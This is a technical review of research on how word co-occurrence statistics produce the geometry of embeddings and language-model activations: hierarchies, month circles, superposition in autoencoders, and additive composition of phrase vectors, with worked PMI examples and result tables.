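The contrast between plants and animals is stronger than the other two because it involves more words, and words on the same side of it tend to co-occur. Nava and Wyart prove that, for any positive curve that decreases with distance, the main contrast is at least as strong at a higher branching point as at a lower one. A small embedding should therefore separate plants from animals before it separates flowers from trees.

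These vectors do not form a parallelogram. The mode that separates "flower" from "tree" is zero for "bird" and "fish", so the difference between "flower" and "tree" is perpendicular to the difference between "bird" and "fish". In a two-by-two table with plants and animals as rows, the interaction would be as large as the column effect. But the columns would be arbitrary, since there is no reason to pair "flower" with "bird" rather than "fish", so Nelder's complaint about meaningless factors applies here.

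Nava and Wyart sampled trees of 15 words from real vocabulary, leaving out words with more than one relevant meaning. They found the predicted order, from coarse to fine, in two sets of vectors. They calculated the first set directly from the modes of M*, so it tests whether co-occurrence in real text follows the taxonomy closely enough, but not whether training finds the modes. The second set contained the vectors that Gemma 2B, a Google language model, uses to score each possible next token. This is the more demanding test because those vectors were not calculated from pair counts. Nava and Wyart conclude that a language model can have hierarchical geometry without any mechanism specific to hierarchies.

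### Why the theory might apply to transformers

A language model has a much more complicated target than word2vec. As Karkada and colleagues point out, next-token prediction depends on the joint distribution of whole sequences. A table of that distribution would need one axis for every position in the context, while M* has only two, so the match with Gemma needs an explanation.

One possible explanation is that language models learn pair statistics before higher-order ones, and later computations build on the geometry that the pair statistics have already established. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026), which uses M* to predict the circular arrangement of the months, cites evidence for this order of learning.

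In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) compared three language models' activations with the text the models were trained on. They studied factual relations such as the one between musicians and their instruments. For each relation, they used eight examples to estimate a linear map from the activation for the subject ("Miles Davis") to the activation from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). They then used the map to edit the subject's activation so that the model would give a different answer, such as "guitar", and recorded how often this worked.

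The success rate of the edits had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects occurred together in the training text. The correlations with the frequency of the subjects alone and the objects alone were weaker, at 0.66 and 0.59. On average, edits worked more than 90% of the time for relations with a co-occurrence count above about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, for which intermediate versions were available, it did not matter when in training a relation reached that count.

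This evidence supports a link between co-occurrence and linear structure but does not test the theory of M*. Merullo and colleagues used raw counts instead of PMI or M*. Their linear maps can also stretch and rotate the subject's vector, whereas a parallelogram requires the same difference for every pair. Because they did not change the training text, something else that varies with frequency could explain the correlation. A model can also answer correctly about a relation without having a good linear map for it. Given a few examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but only 44% of the edits worked. These stars and constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average, and how the model produces the correct answers is an open question.

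In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) studied how a transformer could turn co-occurrence into geometry. An attention head updates a token's activation by adding a weighted average of vectors computed from that token and the ones before it, and the weights depend on the context. Adler and colleagues averaged these weights over a large body of text to get a fixed table of how much each word in the vocabulary attends to each other word. They call this average the head's mean field.

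Starting from the input embeddings, they applied these fixed tables and the model's other components layer by layer. Without fitting any parameters, they reproduced how each token's average activation changes through the layers in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B. The mean field correlates strongly with co-occurrence. They suggest this is why co-occurrence seems to influence the geometry of real models so much.

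The mean field was most accurate early in training. At that stage, replacing every attention head with its mean field left the loss on real text essentially unchanged in three sizes of Pythia, a family of models with versions saved during training. The replacement began to raise the loss around the time the models learned induction, the ability to continue a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of it in the same text.

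One reason for the change is that attention weights become correlated with the vectors they multiply. Suppose a head gives a token a weight of 0.9 in contexts where the token's vector has the value 2, and 0.1 in equally common contexts where the value is 0. The average contribution is 0.9, but the average weight times the average value is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The mean field also leaves out much of the computation that depends on grammar, position or examples in the prompt.

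These results do not derive the geometry of transformers from text alone, because the mean field is an average of a trained model's behaviour. A version that Adler and colleagues built from co-occurrence counts predicted the activations less well. The predicted activations are also averages over every context in which a token occurs. If a model splits "Starbucks" into "star" and "bucks", the average for "bucks" combines contexts about coffee shops, dollars and male deer, and any brand feature would be in the deviations from that average.

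## Circles, curves and clusters from correlated features

Royalty and gender are attributes that a word either has or lacks. The time of year has many values in a fixed order that wraps around, so December is next to January. Language models often represent attributes like this as circles or curves, and they tend to place related words in clusters. Co-occurrence statistics can produce all these shapes without any non-additive combination.

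### Features with more than one dimension

Under the usual form of the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has one direction and one strength. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* whether some features need several directions. Any two unrelated features could be grouped and called one two-dimensional feature, so the definition of a multi-dimensional feature has to exclude such pairs.

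They define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to every input in some set. The feature is reducible if one can rotate and shift the list so that it splits into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
- The inputs fall into two separate groups, and b is zero throughout one of them. Their example is the breed of a dog, when each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

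A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift meets either condition. The days of the week, spaced evenly around a circle, are close to irreducible. Under any rotation, the first coordinate determines the second up to its sign, so the two are far from independent. A line can pass through at most two of the seven points, so b can be zero for at most two days. Because real activations rarely fit the definition exactly, Engels and colleagues measure how nearly each condition holds. One score is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, and the other is the largest share of inputs that lie in a narrow band around a line.

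To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders by similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle. The days and months also did so in Mistral 7B. When they ranked 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by the two scores combined, the days came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. They found few other groups they could interpret, and they do not know whether such features are rare or their method misses them. Their definition does not explain why a model would arrange the months in a circle.

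### Why the months form a circle

In their 2026 paper on symmetry, Karkada and colleagues derive the circle from counts of word pairs. M*, which is closely related to PMI, measures the association between two words, and its strongest modes supply the coordinates of word vectors. They assume that the association between two months depends only on the interval between them, so January and March have the same M* value as June and August. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount leaves the association unchanged.

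Number the months from 0 to 11, and let c(d) be the value of M* for two months that are d apart, counting around the year. Each row of the 12-by-12 table is then the row above it shifted by one place, which makes the matrix circulant. To find its modes, multiply it by the list cos(2πki/12), which completes k cycles in a year. Entry i of the result is

Σ c(d) cos(2πk(i − d)/12) = cos(2πki/12) × Σ c(d) cos(2πkd/12)

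where both sums run over the twelve values of d. Expanding the cosine also produces a term with sines, but it vanishes because c(d) = c(−d). The result is the original list multiplied by a fixed number, so the list is a mode and the number is its eigenvalue. Sines give the same eigenvalue. For k = 1, the coordinates of month i are therefore cos(2πi/12) and sin(2πi/12) on the same scale, and the twelve months are evenly spaced points on a circle.

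The mode with k = 0 has the same value for every month, so it moves the whole circle without changing its shape. The modes with higher k are harmonics, which complete several cycles in a year. Their strength depends on how quickly the association declines with the interval. On Wikipedia the decline is close to exponential, once one allows for the fact that "January" near "April" can mean the previous January or the next one. If the year runs from −1 to 1 and the exponential has width σ, the amplitude of the nth harmonic for many evenly spaced dates is

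aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

A width of 1, which is half a year, gives a₁ = √(2/10.87) = 0.429 and a₂ = √(2/40.48) = 0.222, so the second harmonic is 0.52 times as large as the first. With only twelve dates, the exact ratio is 0.54. A wider exponential lowers the ratio towards 0.5, and a narrower one raises it towards 1. The formula therefore never produces a perfectly flat circle. In three dimensions, the second harmonic bends the circle into a saddle.

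Karkada and colleagues calculated M* for the 25,000 most common words in 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia text. The months fit the exponential well, except for each month's association with itself. That discrepancy adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, so it does not change their order. The predicted circle appears both in word embeddings and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B. The theory predicts the relative sizes of the harmonics better than their overall scale, because it ignores the negative eigenvalues of M*.

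"May" is out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they calculated the axes of the circle. In Gemma, the distortion fades from layer to layer if the prompt makes clear that the word refers to a month, which a theory of fixed word vectors cannot explain.

Historical years do not wrap around, so the same theory predicts an open curve for them. The real curve has kinks at the two world wars, which come up so often in Wikipedia that the association between years no longer depends on the interval alone. Although each coordinate rises and falls like a wave, a linear probe can still read the year from the curve, because a weighted sum of waves with different frequencies can approximate a straight line. The approximation improves as the probe uses more coordinates.

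### Deleting the months' own co-occurrences

If the circle depended only on how often months occur with each other, deleting those counts should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues replaced the co-occurrence of every pair of months with the value expected if the months were independent, which sets that block of M* to zero. In their abstract, they describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. Deleting sentences would also have changed how often months occur with other words, but they did not change those counts in the experiment.

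An embedding with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in the correct order around a circle, and the dot products between their vectors came close to the deleted values. That information could only have come from the rest of the vocabulary. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite.

In a smaller test, Karkada and colleagues built embeddings from just the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the months' block set to zero. The months came out in order, but not when the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, replaced the seasonal words. The researchers chose the seasonal words for their association with the months' vectors, so the test shows that a few such words are enough, but not how common such words are.

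To explain the result, Karkada and colleagues treat the time of year as a hidden variable. Suppose word i has a season tᵢ, and its probability at time t is P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)), where g is largest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words occur independently once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) × (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

Here K is the average of g(t − tᵢ) × g(t − tⱼ) over the year, so it depends only on how far apart the two seasons are. In this model, translation symmetry follows from the hidden variable and applies to every seasonal word.

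The model also explains why the circle survives the deletion. The eigenvalue of the yearly cycle grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words. With 1,200 of them spread evenly over the year, it would be 100 times as large as with the twelve months alone. Setting the months' block to zero cannot change any eigenvalue by more than the block's largest eigenvalue, which does not depend on the number of other words. The proof applies only in the limit of a very large seasonal vocabulary. The gender direction survives the deletion of co-occurrences between "king" and "queen" for a similar reason.

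### Interference that helps

A network that has to compress its input can produce the same shapes. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders to store which words occur in a passage. They treated every 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as one passage. For each passage, they recorded which of 10,000 common words it contained, leaving out words such as "the". This gave 1,621,198 passages for training and 180,133 for validation.

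Each passage is a list f of 10,000 zeros and ones. The autoencoder has a direction wᵢ for each word, adds up the directions of the words that are present, and tries to recover the list from the sum. The sum has far fewer dimensions than there are words. The output for word i is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU( |wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

where the sum runs over all the other words, bᵢ is a learned constant and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term is the word's own contribution, and the sum is interference.

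*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) mainly studies sparse features that occur independently, so interference between them is noise. The best arrangements keep the dot products between feature directions small or negative, and a ReLU with a negative bias removes most of the remaining interference. This explains the regular shapes in the paper, such as pairs of features in opposite directions, but it does not explain why a network would place related features close together. The paper also tests correlated pairs of features, but in data where a few directions could not capture most of the variation.

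When many features are correlated, interference from the others can make up for a feature's own contribution being too small. Suppose two words always occur together and a one-dimensional network represents each as 1/√2. Each output is then the sum of 0.5 from the word itself and 0.5 from interference by the other word, so with bᵢ = 0 both outputs equal 1.

More generally, if the data vary in no more directions than the network has dimensions, the interference in the best linear autoencoder equals (1 − |wᵢ|²) fᵢ, where fᵢ is measured from its average. This is exactly the amount missing from the feature's own contribution, |wᵢ|² fᵢ. If twelve months varied only along the yearly cosine and sine, |wᵢ|² would be 1/6, so each month would supply a sixth of its own reconstruction and the other eleven would supply the rest.

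Prieto and colleagues found the same effect in real text, which lacks this exact structure. When "Beatles" is the only word in the input, the network barely recovers it. In 81% of the validation passages that contain the word, the other words improve its reconstruction. "Christmas" has an output of only 0.2 when it occurs alone, and interference from "December" helps to raise it towards 1. When the related words occur without "Christmas", the ReLU and the negative constant filter out their interference and keep the "Christmas" output close to zero.

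### Bottlenecks, weight decay and opposite pairs

The two ways of handling interference require weights of different sizes. If the network filters interference, each word's own contribution has to be close to 1, so the squared lengths of all the directions add up to about the number of features. The sum is only the number of dimensions if the network uses correlations as the best linear autoencoder does. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the total is about 10,000 with filtering and 200 with correlations. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, therefore favours the solution that uses correlations.

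A narrow bottleneck also favours a circular arrangement. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on twelve artificial features with correlations like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, both the ReLU network and a linear one arranged the features in a circle. From six to ten dimensions, the ReLU network placed the features in opposite pairs, while the linear network kept the arrangement given by the correlations. Six dimensions are just enough for these pairs, because each axis holds two features, one at each end. When one feature of a pair is active, it pushes the other's output below zero, and the ReLU sets that output to zero, which removes the error. With twelve dimensions, each feature has its own axis and the circle disappears from the weights, although the correlations in the data are unchanged.

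On the Wikipedia passages, words formed clear clusters, such as verbs, names and sports, when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but became clear again with weight decay. Some groups of words lost their structure before others. As the number of dimensions grew, the directions for the months became almost orthogonal while those for Roman numerals still had an ordered structure.

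Words for which the network recovered less than 30% of the variance still formed meaningful clusters, so a word's sensible position in a cluster does not mean that the network represents it accurately. Shared correlations can be enough to place a word near related words before the network has enough capacity to distinguish it from them.

An opposite pair stores only the difference between two strengths. Strengths of 0.6 and 0.3 produce the same activation as 0.3 and 0, so this arrangement fails when both features are present. It should therefore be more common for features that rarely occur together. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) tested this in *Hidden, Not Deleted* by changing the data. Across 1,200 training runs, they varied how often features occurred, how many dimensions the autoencoder had, and a gate on two chosen features. Whenever both features were present, the gate removed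 one at random with a fixed probability. The table counts the runs in which the two directions became nearly opposite, with a cosine below −0.9.

| Gate probability | Nearly opposite, out of 240 runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 5.4% |
| 0.25 | 61 | 25.4% |
| 0.5 | 76 | 31.7% |
| 0.75 | 89 | 37.1% |
| 1 | 116 | 48.3% |

This is stronger evidence of cause than a correlation between text statistics and geometry, because the researchers set the statistics themselves. But the gate changes how often each feature occurs as well as how often features occur together. Samanta and colleagues point out that if each feature originally occurs with probability p, a gate with probability g lowers this to p − gp²/2. With the gate always on, a probability of 0.5 falls to 0.375, while one of 0.01 hardly changes. The totals in the table combine common and rare features, so some of the increase could come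 from the features becoming rarer. Samanta and colleagues kept no copies of the trained networks from these runs, so others cannot examine them further.

### Maps without correlated inputs

Some circles and maps arise even when the inputs are uncorrelated. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on pairs of cities from the 1,000 most populous in the US to predict the direction from one city to the other, choosing from eight compass directions. No pair appeared more than once, so co-occurrence could not indicate which cities were close together.

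The network still learned a map of the cities. A linear probe trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The network's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2% when the researchers kept only the directions that encode the coordinates, and to 22.4% when they removed only those directions. The network probably learned the map because subtracting one city's coordinates from the other's solves the task.

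Prieto and colleagues call features of this kind value-coding, because a linear readout gives a quantity such as latitude. Presence-coding features indicate whether something, such as the word "December", is in the input. In their account, presence-coding features form circles only if the data are correlated and space is limited, while value-coding features can form them because a computation needs the values. Months are correlated in a language model's training text, and the model also has to solve calendar problems, so a circle of months doesn't show which explanation applies.

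### Curved but additive

Features with a curved or clustered geometry can still combine by addition. Engels and colleagues write the whole activation as a sum of features, but they let some features occupy a small subspace, and take any position within it, instead of lying along a single direction. A circle of months is therefore evidence against the claim that every feature is one direction, but not against the claim that features add.

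In the autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues, the compressed activation is the sum of the directions of the words present, so the interaction term for "December" and "Christmas" is exactly zero, even when those directions form circles or clusters. An interaction can appear only in the output, after the ReLU. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the output for "Christmas" receives 0.6 from the word itself, 0.3 from "December" and −0.3 from the constant.

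| Words present | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.3 | 0 |
| "December" | 0 | 0 |
| "Christmas" | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Before the ReLU, the surplus for both words together is 0.6 − 0.3 − 0 + (−0.3) = 0. The ReLU changes the −0.3 to 0, so the surplus afterwards is 0.6 − 0.3 − 0 + 0 = 0.3. The network's output is therefore non-additive, although its stored representation is additive.

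An attribute whose values lie on a curve can also combine additively with other attributes. Karkada and colleagues add a season to the model of independent binary attributes that explains the parallelograms of word vectors. Every non-constant mode of PMI with a nonzero eigenvalue then depends only on the season or only on one binary attribute. A word's vector is a point on the seasonal curve plus a fixed contribution from each of its other attributes.

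An interaction would require a mode that depends on the season and another attribute together, as would happen, for example, if plural words were more strongly seasonal than singular ones. One could check by plotting the seasonal curve separately for singular and plural words. The two attributes add if one curve is just a shifted copy of the other, and interact if it is also resized or rotated.

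## Why a phrase's vector differs from the sum of its words

Royalty and gender are attributes of a single word, but a phrase such as "complex number" consists of two words, each with its own vector. The phrase can also have a vector, computed like a word's by counting the words that occur around it. The difference between this vector and the sum of the two word vectors depends on how often both words occur together with a third.

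### Two words and a context

Take two words a and b, and count which words occur with them in short windows of text. The PMI of a context word c with the pair is ln(P(c | a, b) / P(c)), which compares how common c is in windows containing both a and b with how common it is overall. The PMI of c with a alone is ln(P(c | a) / P(c)), and similarly for b. Subtracting these two from the first leaves

ln( P(c | a, b) × P(c) / (P(c | a) × P(c | b)) )

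By Bayes' rule, P(c | a, b) = P(a, b | c) × P(c) / P(a, b), and the same rule applies to P(c | a) and P(c | b). After these substitutions every P(c) cancels, and the result is

PMI(c; a and b) − PMI(c, a) − PMI(c, b) = ln( P(a, b | c) / (P(a | c) P(b | c)) ) − ln( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) )

The first term on the right is the association between a and b within the windows that contain c. The second is their association in the text as a whole. Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2018), in *What the Vec?*, give this identity for all context words at once. They also note that an empty phrase has a PMI of zero with every word. The left side therefore has the form of the surplus in a two-by-two table, with the empty phrase in the cell for neither a nor b. Unlike in such a table, "a" here means any window containing a, whether or not it also contains b.

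Suppose there are 10,000 windows. Words a and b each occur in 1,000 of them and occur together in 100, as expected by chance. Word c occurs in 400 windows (4%), including 100 of those with a (10%), 100 of those with b (10%) and 80 of those with both (80%). Its PMI with each word is ln 2.5 = 0.92, and the two values add up to 1.83. Its actual PMI with the pair is ln 20 = 3.00, which is 1.16 more than the sum.

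The right side of the identity gives the same answer. In the 400 windows with c, a and b would occur together 100 × 100 / 400 = 25 times by chance, but they do so 80 times. The association given c is therefore ln(80 / 25) = ln 3.2 = 1.16, and the overall association is zero.

If the number of windows containing all three words changes while every single-word and pair count stays the same, the difference between the phrase's vector and the sum of its words' vectors still changes.

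| Windows with a, b and c | Predicted by the sum | PMI of c with the pair | Leftover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.83 | 0.92 | −0.92 |
| 25 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 0 |
| 80 | 1.83 | 3.00 | 1.16 |

Frequent pairing alone does not make a phrase's vector differ from the sum of its words' vectors. Suppose a and b occur together in 500 windows, five times as often as chance predicts. Another word d occurs in 400 windows, including 40 with a, 40 with b and 20 with both. These are the counts expected by chance given how often a, b and the pair occur overall, so d has a PMI of zero with each of them, and the pair's PMI equals the sum of the two words' PMIs. If a and b occurred independently within the windows containing d, they would occur together in 4 of them. They occur together in 20, again five times as often, so the association between a and b is the same with d as it is overall, and the two cancel.

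The overall association between two words is a single number, so it shifts the leftover by the same amount in every context. The leftover differs between contexts only if the association between a and b changes with c.

### Paraphrase and dependence errors

A single word sometimes has roughly the meaning of two others, as "king" does of "man" and "royal". Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, proved a formula for how far the vector of any word w differs from the sum of the vectors of a and b. For each context word c,

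PMI(w, c) = PMI(a, c) + PMI(b, c) + ρ(c) + σ(c) − τ

Here σ(c) is the association between a and b given c, and τ is their overall association. The difference σ(c) − τ, left over from the identity, is the dependence error. The paraphrase error, ρ(c) = ln(P(c | w) / P(c | a, b)), measures how much the neighbours of w differ from those of the pair. If w is the phrase itself, written as one token with the same neighbours, ρ is zero.

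In the worked example, suppose c occurs in 60% of the windows around w and 80% of the windows around the pair. The paraphrase error is then ln(0.6/0.8) = −0.29. Adding this error and the dependence error of 1.16 to the sum, 1.83, gives 2.71, which is ln(0.6/0.04), the PMI of w with c.

The formula is exact for PMI. It carries over to embeddings, which have far fewer dimensions than there are context words, only under further assumptions:

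- The dot product of a word's vector and a context word's vector equals their PMI.
- The map from a word's list of PMI values to its embedding preserves addition, at least approximately.
- The vectors of the context words span all the dimensions of the embedding.
- Every set of words in the formula has a nonzero probability of occurring together in a window.

The map preserves addition exactly if the embedding minimises the squared error in PMI, but word2vec's map is nonlinear. Allen and Hospedales do not resolve this problem, and rely on the linear behaviour others have observed in word2vec. If the assumptions hold, the embedding of w is the sum of the other two embeddings plus a fixed linear function of the errors. The overall association τ then contributes a multiple of the same vector for every phrase, so it cannot give a phrase its own direction.

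Word2vec also violates the first assumption, because its dot products approximate PMI − ln k, where k is the number of random pairs it draws for each real pair. The sum of two word vectors therefore subtracts ln k twice, while a single vector subtracts it once. With k = 5, the extra ln k is 1.61 in every context, which is larger than the leftover in the worked example.

Naito, Yokoi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Additive Compositionality*, found that such discrepancies are too large to ignore, both in word2vec and in GloVe, another method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence. They correct for this by subtracting the frequency-weighted average vector from each word's vector. They prove that the dot products then equal PMI except for terms that become negligible when all the PMI values are small. On real text, the subtraction brought the dot products much closer to PMI. It also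 made the correct word appear up to 3.5 times as often among the 100 words nearest to a sum of word vectors. Gains on whole sentences were smaller. On one set of sentence pairs, the correlation between human similarity ratings and the similarity of summed word vectors rose from 0.53 to 0.55 for word2vec and from 0.32 to 0.37 for GloVe.

### Do paraphrases explain analogies?

Allen and Hospedales used their theorem to explain why king − man + woman is close to "queen". Moving "man" to the other side gives king + woman ≈ queen + man. These sums are close if the two pairs of words have similar neighbours and their dependence errors are similar enough to cancel. Cancellation is more plausible here than for a phrase because the σ of one pair offsets the σ of the other, and likewise for τ. In a phrase, σ and τ would have to offset each other, and there is no particular reason for them to match.

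Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, tested this on text8, a 100-million-character sample of Wikipedia. They first compared word2vec's vectors with those a linear map from PMI would give. The correlation averaged 0.643 over 10,000 words, and they thought the relationship might be linear enough for the theory.

The paraphrases did worse. Only 16% of the word pairs needed for a standard set of analogies, such as "king" with "woman", occurred together within a window of five words, so the error terms are undefined for the other pairs. Yet word2vec vectors trained on the same text with the same window size reached the usual accuracy on the analogies.

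Where the terms were defined, the paraphrase errors were smaller than the dependence errors. Their average lengths ranged from 97 to 432 across the 30 types of analogy, compared with 514 to 1,302 for the dependence errors. The paraphrase errors were still too large for the right answer to stand out. Fournier and Dunbar ranked about 100 million pairs of common words by how closely each paraphrased the first pair in an analogy. The average rank of the correct pair was between 727,000 and 52 million, depending on the type of analogy. The average rank was still poor when they considered only pairs that included one of the correct words.

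These measurements are rough. Many logarithms were infinite because of missing counts, and Fournier and Dunbar replaced them with large finite numbers, so the size of an error partly reflects how little text there was. Their ranking also compares P(pair | context) between pairs, which depends on how common each pair is, while the paraphrase error does not. Even if the theory concerns true probabilities, which a larger text would estimate better, it would still not explain how word2vec learned the analogies from the small text. If "king" and "woman" never occur in the same window, the pair has no neighbours that could have influenced training.

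The identity still holds, because it is algebra and applies to any probabilities that are defined. The link between word2vec and PMI also holds, though more loosely. Fournier and Dunbar also accept that differences such as the one between "walk" and "walked" are more parallel than chance would produce, though only weakly. But the claim that analogies work because the paraphrases are close fails. An explanation based on how each word co-occurs with the rest of the vocabulary, such as the model of independent attributes, does not require that "king" and "woman" ever occur together.

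### When the average is accurate

Tian, Okazaki and Inui (2015), in *The Mechanism of Additive Composition*, compared a phrase's own vector with the average of its two word vectors instead of their sum. They scaled the vectors so that phrase vectors have an average length of 1. Let π₁ be the share of occurrences of "tax" that are not next to "rate", and π₂ the share of occurrences of "rate" that are not next to "tax". In an ideal, infinitely large text, they prove that

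distance from the phrase vector to the average ≤ √( ½(π₁² + π₂² + π₁π₂) )

The bound is 0 if the two words occur only next to each other, 0.61 if half of each word's occurrences are apart from the other word, and close to 1.22 if nearly all are. The distance would also be 1.22 if the phrase vector and the two word vectors were unrelated, so a bound near 1.22 is uninformative.

The proof divides the occurrences of "tax" into those next to "rate" and the rest. The vector for "tax" is approximately (1 − π₁) times the phrase vector plus π₁ times a vector for the remaining occurrences, and the vector for "rate" divides similarly. Both word vectors contain the phrase vector, so averaging them preserves it. The vectors for the remaining occurrences are roughly independent, so they partly cancel. If they are also unrelated to the phrase vector, the squared distance between the phrase vector and the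 average is ¼((π₁ + π₂)² + π₁² + π₂²), which is the square of the bound. Any positive correlation with the phrase vector makes the distance smaller.

This division would not normally hold after taking logarithms, because the logarithm of a mixture is not the same mixture of the logarithms. Tian and colleagues add 1/n to each probability before taking the logarithm, where n is the vocabulary size. Most context words have probabilities that are small compared with 1/n, and over that short range the logarithm is nearly a straight line.

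The bound is smallest for words that are as dependent as possible, while in the theorem of Allen and Hospedales independent words have no dependence error. The two results are compatible because the bound applies to the average of the word vectors and the theorem to their sum. If "Burkina" and "Faso" occurred only together, every context word would have the same PMI with "Burkina", with "Faso" and with the phrase. The sum would then be exactly twice the phrase's vector, and the average would match it. The dependence error in each context would be minus the PMI of either word, which is large, but it would change only the length of the vector. An accurate average is therefore weak evidence that a phrase gets its meaning from its parts, because the vectors of the parts may already reflect the contexts of the phrase.

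Tian and colleagues tested the theory on 45,398 unordered two-word phrases that each occurred more than 200 times in the British National Corpus, which has about 100 million words. The bound held approximately when they used the logarithm or square root of the probabilities, but not when they used the probabilities themselves. The theory's assumptions fit the data less well. One assumption is that the ratio of a context word's probability near a target to its overall probability follows a power law. Only 16% of context words passed a test of this assumption, although the average over many words was close to the predicted shape.

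Average error can be a misleading way to judge composition. In the comparison of functions, raw probabilities had a lower average error than logarithms on the observed phrases, but they did much worse when the vectors had to reflect similarity of meaning.

Averaging word vectors gives "tax rate" and "rate tax" the same vector. Tian and colleagues addressed this by labelling context words by position, so that two words share labelled contexts only when they are in the right order. With these labels, the vector for "pose problem" was close to that for "arise dilemma" but not to that for "dilemma arise". The bound again held for phrases in the right order, but the errors for reversed phrases exceeded it.

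### Giving a phrase its own vector

Treating a phrase as a single word directly avoids composition errors. Mikolov and colleagues did this for pairs of words that appear side by side unusually often. The score they used to choose the pairs measures how strongly adjacent words are associated overall, not the part of that association that varies with the context.

In the worked examples, the first pair, a and b with 100 shared windows, occurs together no more often than expected by chance, so a rule based on overall association would not select it, even though the leftover for c is 1.16. The second pair, with 500 shared windows, would score five times as high, even though the leftover for d is zero. The rule also tends to select words that rarely occur apart, and the average of the word vectors is most accurate for those words.

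Mikolov and colleagues applied the rule to the text two to four times, lowering the threshold each time, so that phrases could become parts of longer phrases. They then trained vectors for the phrases and tested them on 3,218 analogies, such as "Montreal" is to "Montreal Canadiens" as "Toronto" is to "Toronto Maple Leafs". With about one billion words of news text and 300 dimensions, the best version answered 47% correctly. With 33 billion words, 1,000 dimensions and the entire sentence as context, accuracy reached 72%, but fell to 66% when they reduced the text to 6 billion words. These results show that phrase vectors can be useful, but not how much better they are than sums of word vectors, because Mikolov and colleagues did not test sums.

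The main limitation is that most phrases are too rare to have reliable vectors. In the British National Corpus, Tian and colleagues found about 16,000 words that occurred more than 200 times. These words could form about 256 million ordered pairs, but only about 46,000 pairs occurred that often. For the rest, one has to calculate a vector from the vectors of the two words.

### Adding a three-way term

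Frandsen and Ge (2019), in *Understanding Composition of Word Embeddings via Tensor Decomposition*, keep the sum but add a correction that depends on both words:

phrase vector = v(a) + v(b) + T(v(a), v(b))

If word vectors have d dimensions, T is a table of d × d × d numbers. Each of the correction's d coordinates is a weighted sum of the products of every number in v(a) with every number in v(b), and T contains the weights. All phrases of one grammatical type, such as an adjective with a noun, use the same table, so even a rare phrase can have a correction.

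The correction comes from a model in which the text has a slowly changing topic, and words are more likely to occur if their vectors point towards it. For grammatically linked words, the probability of the second word also depends on T. Frandsen and Ge prove that in this model, the logarithm of the probability of a group of words is approximately the squared length of the sum of their vectors, divided by 2d, minus a constant. The correction is part of the sum whenever a and b form a phrase. If one substitutes these expressions into the leftover from the identity, the lengths and the dot products between pairs of word vectors all cancel, leaving

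leftover for context word c ≈ (1/d) × v(c) · T(v(a), v(b))

In the worked example, where the leftover is 1.16, the dot product of the correction and the vector for c would therefore have to be 1.16d. Frandsen and Ge call the leftover PMI3, a version of PMI for three words. They count a and b as a pair only when the two are grammatically linked.

Frandsen and Ge trained the model on English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 68,279 words, using a parser to find adjectives with their nouns and verbs with their objects. The correction made the words nearest to a phrase more specific. For "complex numbers", the plain sum was near "number", "function" and "integers", while the corrected vector was near "eigenvalues", "hermitian" and "quaternions". For "national park", the correction brought in "yosemite", "denali" and "snowdonia". It also brought in unrelated words, such as "rhythmically" for "complex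 numbers". They suspect this is because counts of three words appearing together are so sparse.

With the full correction, however, the vectors agreed less well with human judgements of similarity than plain sums did. The test used 108 pairs of phrases of each type, which 54 people had rated. Frandsen and Ge therefore multiplied the correction by a weight, which they chose using the ratings of 18 people and tested on those of the other 36, rotating the groups. For adjectives with nouns, the best weights were between 0.2 and 0.4. The table gives rank correlations with the human ratings for three sets of word vectors, including CBOW, a variant of word2vec. The last column uses a sum that gives rare words more weight, with no correction.

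| Phrases | Word vectors | Plain sum | Sum with weighted correction | Rare words weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective and noun | Frandsen and Ge's own | 0.446 | 0.460 | 0.482 |
| Adjective and noun | GloVe | 0.357 | 0.368 | 0.429 |
| Adjective and noun | CBOW | 0.471 | 0.474 | 0.489 |
| Verb and object | Frandsen and Ge's own | 0.379 | 0.379 | 0.378 |
| Verb and object | GloVe | 0.397 | 0.410 | 0.387 |
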